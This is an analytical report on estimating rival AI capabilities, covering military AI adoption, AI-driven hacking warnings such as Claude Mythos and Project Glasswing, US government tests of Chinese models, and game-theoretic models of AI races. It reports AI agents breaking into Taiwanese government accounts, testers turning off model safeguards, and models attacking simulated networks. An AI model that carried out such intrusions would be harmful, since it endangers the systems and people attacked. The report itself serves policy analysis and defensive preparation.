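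For the same reason, intelligence on adoption can be worth more than intelligence on the best model. Analysts can already use public tests to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models to within several months. A 25% error in estimating a 24-month deployment lag shifts the expected date by six months, and analysts have much less public evidence to correct it. A planner who learns that Chinese headquarters will be using AI a year earlier than expected can change exercises, purchases or deception methods.

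The model lead may matter more than this argument allows, for two reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) considers the possibility that military AI will spread quickly because it resembles commercial products, although Ding and Dafoe doubt that buying a technology is the same as absorbing it. The deployment lag may also shrink after the first model. Once a headquarters has organised its data, trained its staff and connected one model, it may be able to replace that model with a better one in weeks. Its advantage would then depend again on whether it has the best model.

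### How quickly the two countries are adopting AI

The Pentagon is trying to shorten its deployment lag. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, ordered officials to arrange for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules that delay adoption. ChatGPT was deployed nearly eight months after that order, but it was a new product on the platform, and updates to an approved product should be quicker.

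The order also launched a project to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". If the project came anywhere near that goal, stolen designs and captured equipment would be worth more to American forces, because absorbing them would take up less of the time in which they are useful.

Chatbot use has grown quickly. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to the official James Mazol, quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Yet *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more users in a single week than Mazol gave for the platform's entire history. The officials must have counted differently or at different times. A foreign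 service that tried to measure American adoption by counting users would have the same problem, and would also count people who use ChatGPT to fill in travel forms. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, also said the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything.

Evidence on the Chinese military comes largely from its purchasing documents. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. Most requests for command, intelligence and targeting products had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Such deadlines suggest rapid experiments, but they do not show how many products reached ordinary units. Plumb and Horowitz complain that American pilot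 projects often produce impressive results but then fail to spread, and Chinese ones may well do the same.

The Chinese military does seem able to reach beyond its traditional suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, found that companies with no declared state ownership won 764 of the military's AI contracts, more than either other group of suppliers. Partly on such evidence, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes China's system as built to spread technology through the armed forces. The institute's earlier *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) was based on Ding's view that China is worse at spreading innovations than at producing them. Ding's argument concerns the whole economy, so both views could be right. But if armed forces depend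 on civilian industry as much as Ding and Dafoe think, weak adoption in Chinese companies would eventually hold the military back too.

Figures on industry are inconclusive because none of those cited here directly compares American and Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) gives Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses used AI, though the share exceeded 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In 2025 China's government set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 for AI agents, smart devices and similar products, but this is not evidence of actual use.

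Better measures include how long a new system takes to reach its first operational use, how long an update takes and how often other units copy a successful project, all of which the Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the Pentagon track. An intelligence service could look for the same things in a rival's forces. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that China might reach a breakthrough later than the United States but benefit from it sooner. These measures would help show whether that was happening.

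### Cyber operations and the Mythos warning

Criminal groups and intelligence units that hack can skip most of the steps that delay an army, because they already work through software and don't need a testing office's approval to try a new model. In early July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwanese government systems for four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, relays these findings from the Israeli security firm Dream, which could not identify the model. Lee also cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. Both firms have some interest in alarming potential customers, but the Taiwanese government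 confirmed that AI agents had carried out an intrusion.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had publicly warned of what was coming. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

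Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic expected that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

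On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged companies to install security patches faster, replace software that no longer receives them and disconnect systems that don't need to be online. The statement did not specify what would happen within months, but CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American models faster than the agencies had anticipated.

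CyberScoop judged the warning accurate. By December, the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests, so Glasswing's partners had about eight months to prepare.

In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a risk to the country's critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The ministry could learn that these models existed from their developers' public announcements. Secret intelligence could have revealed which flaws the models had found in software that Chinese power stations and banks use.

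Chinese defenders were less able than American defenders to act on such warnings because they did not have Mythos to search their own software. They still benefited from some of the American work, since a repair to Linux or a web browser protects users in Beijing as well as in Washington. To that extent, early warning in cyber defence is less zero-sum than the race to build the best model.

### How much time a warning buys

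A warning has value to defenders if it lets them repair software before attackers can find the same flaws. Let N be the number of known flaws, r the number that programmers can repair each month and w the months of warning. Then:

Flaws repaired in time = min(N, r × w)

If programmers know of 500 flaws and can repair 100 a month, each of the first five months of warning lets them repair 100 flaws. A sixth month adds no value unless someone finds more flaws.

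In practice, repairs are usually the bottleneck. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). If the 217 repairs took the seven months since Glasswing began, the pace was 31 a month. At that pace, eight months of warning would allow about 250 repairs, or 5 per cent of the 4,866, and fixing them all would take 13 years.

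The true pace of repair is probably faster than that. Many of the reports may be recent, the ledger may be slow to record repairs, and programmers can use AI to write repairs. Large companies can also work much faster than volunteers who maintain free software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. But while maintainers have thousands of flaws left to repair, reporting another thousand does not protect anyone sooner. Doubling the number of programmers would help as much as doubling the warning time.

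Information about which flaws attackers are likely to use would help more. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If that share held for the 4,866 reports, attackers would exploit about 68 of them, and maintainers could repair those in little more than two months at 31 a month. No source could identify all 68 in advance, but a spy or a captured server that revealed which products a hacking group was studying could help defenders more than another month's notice of a new model.

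The backlog is also a target for acquisitive intelligence. Anthropic initially published only cryptographic fingerprints of many unrepaired flaws, which let it withhold the details and still prove later what it had found. A thief who obtained the full reports could begin attacking at once, without Mythos or any similar model. Each report would lose most of its value once users installed the repair.

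Some users install repairs very late. If a power station can update its control system only during a yearly shutdown, there is a two-in-three chance that the shutdown falls within an eight-month warning. Software that its maker no longer supports will not be repaired, so its owner can use the warning only to replace or isolate it. According to Martin, attacks as of September had not risen in proportion to the record number of reported flaws, which suggests that many of these users still had some time.

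### The same model in a headquarters and a hacking unit

Suppose the leader has a model seven months before its rival, and both use it for military planning and hacking. The planning figures in the table come from the earlier example, and the one-month lag for hacking is an assumption.

| | Planning in army headquarters | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's deployment lag | 36 months | 1 month |
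| Rival's deployment lag | 24 months | 1 month |
| Who uses the model first | The rival, by 5 months | The leader, by 7 months |
| Effect of misjudging the rival's lag by a quarter | 6 months | About a week |
| Most useful intelligence | Which units use AI, for which decisions, and how quickly they update it | When the rival will have the ability, and which software it is studying |
| Likely sources | Purchasing documents, exercises, training courses | Tests of released models, traces of intrusions, secret sources on unreleased models |
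| What the holder can do in response | Change purchases, training and plans over several years | Repair or disconnect systems within weeks or months |

Stealing the model's weights would also help the rival's hackers much more than its planners. The hackers could use them within a month and would gain most of the seven months. Without the theft, the planners could have spent those months organising data and training staff with an older or openly available model, then switched to the better one when it arrived. If that preparation caused their delay, the stolen weights would hardly bring the planning system forward.

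## How well a rival's AI capabilities can be estimated

Most of what foreign analysts know about a rival's AI comes from public material, because developers sell their models, write papers about them and advertise for staff. Secret sources matter most for unreleased models and for plans.

### What each source reveals

Testing a released model is the most direct way to learn what it can do. But the results cover only the tasks the tester chose, and the developer may have finished the model months earlier.

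Developers publish technical papers on how they built their models, sometimes with enough detail for an analyst to check their claims. In its V3 paper, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time and calculated the $5.6 million training cost at $2 an hour. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the reported chip time, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the rated 16-bit speed of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the reported chip time was believable. Developers disclose much less about training data, failed experiments and total spending, which they prefer to keep private.

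An analyst can estimate a data centre's power supply from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and electrical substation. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a site that can draw 100 megawatts can power 50,000 to 100,000 chips. The photographs do not show which chips are inside, or whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Purchase and customs records can narrow the range, but they miss smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

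Job advertisements can reveal a change of direction early, such as when a model developer starts looking for chip designers, but companies also advertise jobs they never fill. Military procurement records show what the armed forces want to buy. They are poor evidence of whether the supplier delivered it or whether it worked, and they are unlikely to include the most secret purchases.

Intercepted communications and human sources can provide information about unreleased models. An engineer's message might disclose a test score months before a model's release, but the engineer could be boasting or repeating a rumour, and a recruited employee may know little about other teams' work. Analysts also need to know whether their sources are independent. In the earlier example of a company deciding when to release a model, one report that was 80 per cent reliable raised the estimated chance of a close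 rival from 40 to 73 per cent. A second report would raise it to 91 per cent if it were independent, but would leave it at 73 per cent if both reports came from the same rumour.

American developers can also learn about Chinese rivals from their own records of what Chinese users ask their models. For instance, Anthropic's records suggested that DeepSeek was working on automatic grading of answers. But customers can hide their identity by buying access through resellers, and a rival that is only testing a model may look much like one that is copying it.

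### Government tests of Chinese models

The most detailed public estimates of Chinese models come from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI ran the published weights on cloud servers under its own control. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science test, to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. Its estimates of ability, θ, and difficulty, δ, rest on this formula:

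P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields and converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means about 14 times the odds, so V4 would be expected to solve about 7 per cent of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

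In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the gap depends heavily on the test. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software (public) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks (public) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
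| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: competition mathematics (public) | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate models at this level, so an analyst who saw only those scores could wrongly conclude that Z.ai had caught up. Across all its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

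CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its results have political uses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But CAISI later found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Publishing that result makes its criticisms of DeepSeek more credible.

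Quick assessments can be less thorough. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and British and American testers published their results a week later, before Moonshot had released the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on that test, while CAISI had published a score of 21 per cent two weeks earlier. Differences of a few points between separate reports therefore mean little.

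The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average therefore understates the risk to a defender. The simulation was easier than a real attack in one respect, because nobody was defending the network.

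### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer uses only internally, so tests of released models usually give a lower bound on the developer's capabilities. The best-documented American example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for six weeks and then withheld from general release.

In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 19 points more than Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, on both PortBench and ExploitBench. A foreign analyst who could test only Opus 4.8 of the two would have badly underestimated Anthropic's capabilities. The analyst's estimate of American AI as a whole would have been closer, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also on sale and came within two points of Mythos Preview on PortBench, though it was 16 points behind on ExploitBench.

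These figures come from one company and describe a model it chose to announce. A company that kept quiet about its best model would leave no such evidence, and no comparable figures exist for Chinese developers. Moonshot promised to release the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro 11 days after launch, and Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. Customers could already use the models when those delays began, so the delays do not show how long the companies had used them internally. Chinese developers have less compute to spare and need customers, which probably encourages them to release early, but that could change if one built a model that greatly sped up its research.

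Some evidence suggests that a Chinese company has built a more dangerous model than it released. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. Even with this ability reduced, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The earlier version was presumably better at writing such attacks, but nobody outside the company has measured by how much.

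### Looking stronger or weaker

A developer can look stronger by choosing which test results to publish, or by training a model on problems like those in well-known tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for such work, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reports progress on a test that Moonshot wrote. Nobody outside the company could run the weights when it published these figures.

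Some of a rival's claims about its AI are easier to check than others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Software maintainers can confirm whether each flaw exists, so the claim is better evidence than a test score that only Z.ai has seen.

Cost figures can mislead readers who overlook what they exclude. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, but that figure excluded the much larger cost of training V3. Prices can also mislead, because a company may sell below cost and one model may use more tokens than another for the same job. CAISI therefore compared what V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost on tasks that both solved, and found that V4 ranged from 53 per cent less expensive to 41 per cent more expensive.

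A model can also look weaker than it is if it refuses a tester's requests or gets poor instructions. For this reason, CAISI turned off some safeguards on American models and used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how GLM-5.2 should lay out its answers to mathematics problems. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. A company that uses smuggled chips has reason to understate its computing power, and one that is raising money has reason to exaggerate its progress.

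Observers may also explain a model's weak results in ways that the evidence cannot support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude. They might, but Moonshot might also have spent less effort on hacking, and its next model did much better within about three months.

### The DeepSeek surprise

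On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Yet DeepSeek had let the public try a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, and a month before Nvidia's fall it had published the $5.6 million estimate of V3's training cost in its paper on that model. Its papers had also described some of its main methods for saving memory and compute.

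Besides press profiles and other early signs, The Cipher Brief points to compute subsidies in DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, whose scheme was the largest in China, worth up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year. The article concedes that DeepSeek might have been very hard to pick out among all of China's technology companies. Press coverage and city subsidies would have been weak warnings on their own, because many companies that never matched OpenAI had them too. The November preview was a much better warning, because testing it would have cost almost nothing and would have shown that a Chinese company had a working reasoning model only two months after OpenAI released its first.

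Officials and investors therefore went wrong mainly in interpreting public facts. Few asked what the $5.6 million covered, or whether cheaper training would reduce or increase demand for chips.

The Cipher Brief's article recommends that the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole American intelligence community, regularly report on which technologies will matter. The Council would draw on companies in America and allied countries, and brief Congress and the public every year. The article also recommends collecting more intelligence on foreign technology, expanding a small office for economic security and emerging technology into a full centre, and letting analysts talk more freely to American companies. Agencies treat such conversations as "foreign intelligence collection", which requires burdensome approval.

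Easier contact with companies would probably have helped most in this case, because engineers could have explained the V3 paper in an afternoon. More secret collection would have added little to what DeepSeek had already published, though it might have revealed R1's release date.

Similar reactions followed later Chinese releases. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could cut the American lead to weeks. The hacking tests published three days later did not support so short a lead, at least in that field. Experts can also underestimate Chinese models. In the newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026), a specialist in open models admits to a period of "denial" about Chinese models and to thinking, "Surely the models aren't as good as they look."

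### The missile gap

American intelligence made a much larger error about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In August 1958, American agencies estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. In early 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

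The agencies based their forecasts on what Soviet factories could produce, and they had few photographs to test them against. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made estimating harder by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, the Soviet leadership built only a handful of its first missile and waited for a better design, because the first was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a huge launch site with a railway line.

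In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Further missions photographed the places where analysts expected to find launch sites. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four in service, while the United States already had dozens.

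The cost of the error is hard to isolate. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap, so fear of one cannot fully explain the request. The United States also kept expanding its missile force after the photographs had shown there was no gap, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. President Johnson nevertheless believed the error had been expensive. In his 1967 remarks about satellites, he said the country had been building things it did not need.

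Satellite photographs worked well for counting missiles because a launch site was large, slow to build and held a known number of them, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in hours and store in any data centre. Photographs of data centres are more like the missile estimates of 1958, because they show how much a country could produce. An analyst who assumes that a rival uses every chip to train the largest possible model is repeating the reasoning that led to the belief in a missile gap.

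Released AI models are far easier to study than Soviet missiles were. American officials could not buy a Soviet missile and test it, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can download a Chinese model and run it as often as it likes. Published estimates of the American lead in released models mostly differ by months. Estimates of capabilities a rival keeps secret could be wrong by much more, and satellite images are unlikely to correct them.

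### How agencies have reorganised

The CIA created a centre for China and another for technology and transnational issues in 2021. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023, whose main task is to protect American AI from foreign theft and interference. The CIA also briefs some AI companies.

An agency outside the intelligence community has done much of the public work on foreign models. Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, and since then it has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. NIST, which now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Because it works in the open, other researchers can question its methods, which they could not do with a classified estimate.

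Congress is considering further changes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) in May. The bill has a section on a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Other sections cover standards for intelligence analysis, a technology fellowship and a task force on warning of a crisis between China and Taiwan.

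The bill has eleven sections specifically on AI. Most concern the agencies' own use of AI or the security of AI systems. For example, they ban certain models on intelligence computers and require clear labels on AI outputs used to choose targets. One section covers assessments of how exports might spread AI-related technology to other countries. None creates a centre for estimating foreign AI capabilities like the one proposed after the DeepSeek surprise.

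The bill would also shrink the office of the Director of National Intelligence. It would abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer post and, within 90 days of becoming law, close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which helps agencies adopt new technology. The National Intelligence University, which trains analysts, would move to the Defense Department's university. These changes might save money and remove duplication, but they would leave the Director with fewer technical staff to coordinate work on foreign AI.

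## What knowing a rival's progress does to a race

A government or company that learns how advanced a rival's AI is may speed up or slow down, and the rival may change its own plans in response. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of such races, and in most of them a developer can move faster by accepting a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Information therefore affects how dangerous the race is as well as who wins it. News about a rival tends to slow a race when one side is too far behind to catch up or when the rival has clearly slowed down, and to speed it up when the two are close.

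### Seeing a rival's capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Everyone gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

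The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to skimping on safety.

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

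In the first column, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. Cutting its safety by 0.02 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, but would also add two percentage points of disaster risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. Weak teams take the most risk, because they rarely win otherwise. When both capabilities are public, the leader only has to keep the other team from overtaking it. It can set its safety level equal to its lead, because the other team could then win only by dropping its own safety level to zero, which would make a disaster certain.

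Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes some races much safer and others much more dangerous. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the leader takes a 40 per cent risk when it doesn't know the other team's capability and no risk when it does. If they are 1.9 and 1.8, knowing raises the leader's risk from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. At high enmity, the extra danger in close races outweighs the extra safety in the others.

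The last column differs because µ is so small. At that value, teams that cannot see each other's progress never choose a safety level above 0.33, whereas a visible lead of 0.25 lets the leader choose 0.5.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing, even about themselves, because nobody could tell how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the second and third rows.

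### Why rivals spy even if it hurts both

A small extension of this model can represent spying. Suppose that e = 1 and µ = 2, and that team A learns team B's capability without B suspecting it. A can then work out B's score and choose the highest level of safety that still beats it. If A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1, A would have won without spying at a safety of 0.75, and can now raise its safety to almost 1. If A's capability is 1 and B's is 1.5, A would have lost, but can now win by cutting its safety from 0.5 to just under 0.25.

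| Who knows the other's capability | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| A, secretly | 0.50 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Both, openly | 0.29 | 0.29 | 42% |

Each team does better by spying, whether or not the other spies. When both spy, both end up worse off than if neither did, and the risk of disaster is higher. A treaty against spying would help both teams, but each would gain by secretly breaking it.

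One-sided spying leaves the risk of disaster unchanged in this example, because A's added care when it is ahead offsets its added recklessness when it is behind. The risk rises only when both teams know everything and each knows that the other does. The United States and China each assume that the other is spying, so they are probably closer to the last row than to the middle one, though neither sees the other's best models clearly.

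### Close and distant rivals

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. They compare the same three levels of information and add a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises a state's chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. They point out that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects, since states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close have reason to compete harder.

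The earlier model's result is bleak partly because even the smallest lead guarantees victory in it. If a slightly better AI system gave a state only a slightly better chance of victory, close rivals would gain less by abandoning safety, and openness might do less harm. In AI competition, a small lead usually matters less in selling chatbots than in hacking.

A wide gap can restrain the state that is behind, but it can also encourage that state to race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, or pause. In one possible outcome, the leader feels secure enough to pause,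 and the follower races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A leader that publicised a large lead to discourage its rival could therefore encourage it to race if the leader then slowed down.

A rival's breakthrough is also evidence that something can be done. Roussel and colleagues find that states race more readily when they are confident about what superintelligence would require, and that moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed.

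Sharing information can sometimes help prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side would lose by breaking it. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

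### Finding out that a rival has stopped

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms, each of which keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at a known rate, called the hazard.

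A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once this condition holds:

∂ log π / ∂tᵢ ≤ λ(t)

Here π is the firm's profit, tᵢ is its own level of technology and λ(t) is the hazard at that level. The left side is the percentage by which further progress raises profit. If another year of progress would add 30 per cent to all later profits, the firm should continue if the hazard is 20 per cent a year and stop if it is 40 per cent.

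When each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race never goes past the point where this condition first holds for two firms that are level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

Slow detection weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops racing loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's continued progress still exposes both to disaster. If detection is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. In the paper's main numerical example, the hazard is 100 per cent a year if the unit of time is a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average, provided that each firm is certain the other is rational.

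Doubt about the rival does far more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. If a stop takes two years on average to detect, their example gives three zones of trust, measured by the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational:

- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.
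- Above 17 per cent, a firm may find it worthwhile to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

As detection gets faster, restraint can disappear and then return, because the race can end in two ways. Both firms can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms that each believe there is about an 8 per cent chance that their rival is rational. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

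| Average time to detect a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes more than about 2.3 years to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm does better to stop on time, because breaking the agreement to wait for proof would mean years in a dangerous race. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is the better choice, so both firms wait and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither firm stops. If detection takes less than about seven months, a rational rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first better than racing.

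Restraint comes back only weakly. At six months and 8 per cent trust, the paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 90 per cent. If each firm thought the other had an even chance of being rational, the limit would be below 1 per cent. The reversal happens only within a narrow band of trust, between roughly 7 and 12 per cent in this example. Above that band, better detection does not remove the firms' chance to stop. A government that distrusts its rival almost completely might therefore have reason to worry about slightly improving both sides' surveillance, but otherwise this is a weak argument against doing so.

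### Progress that stays inside the company

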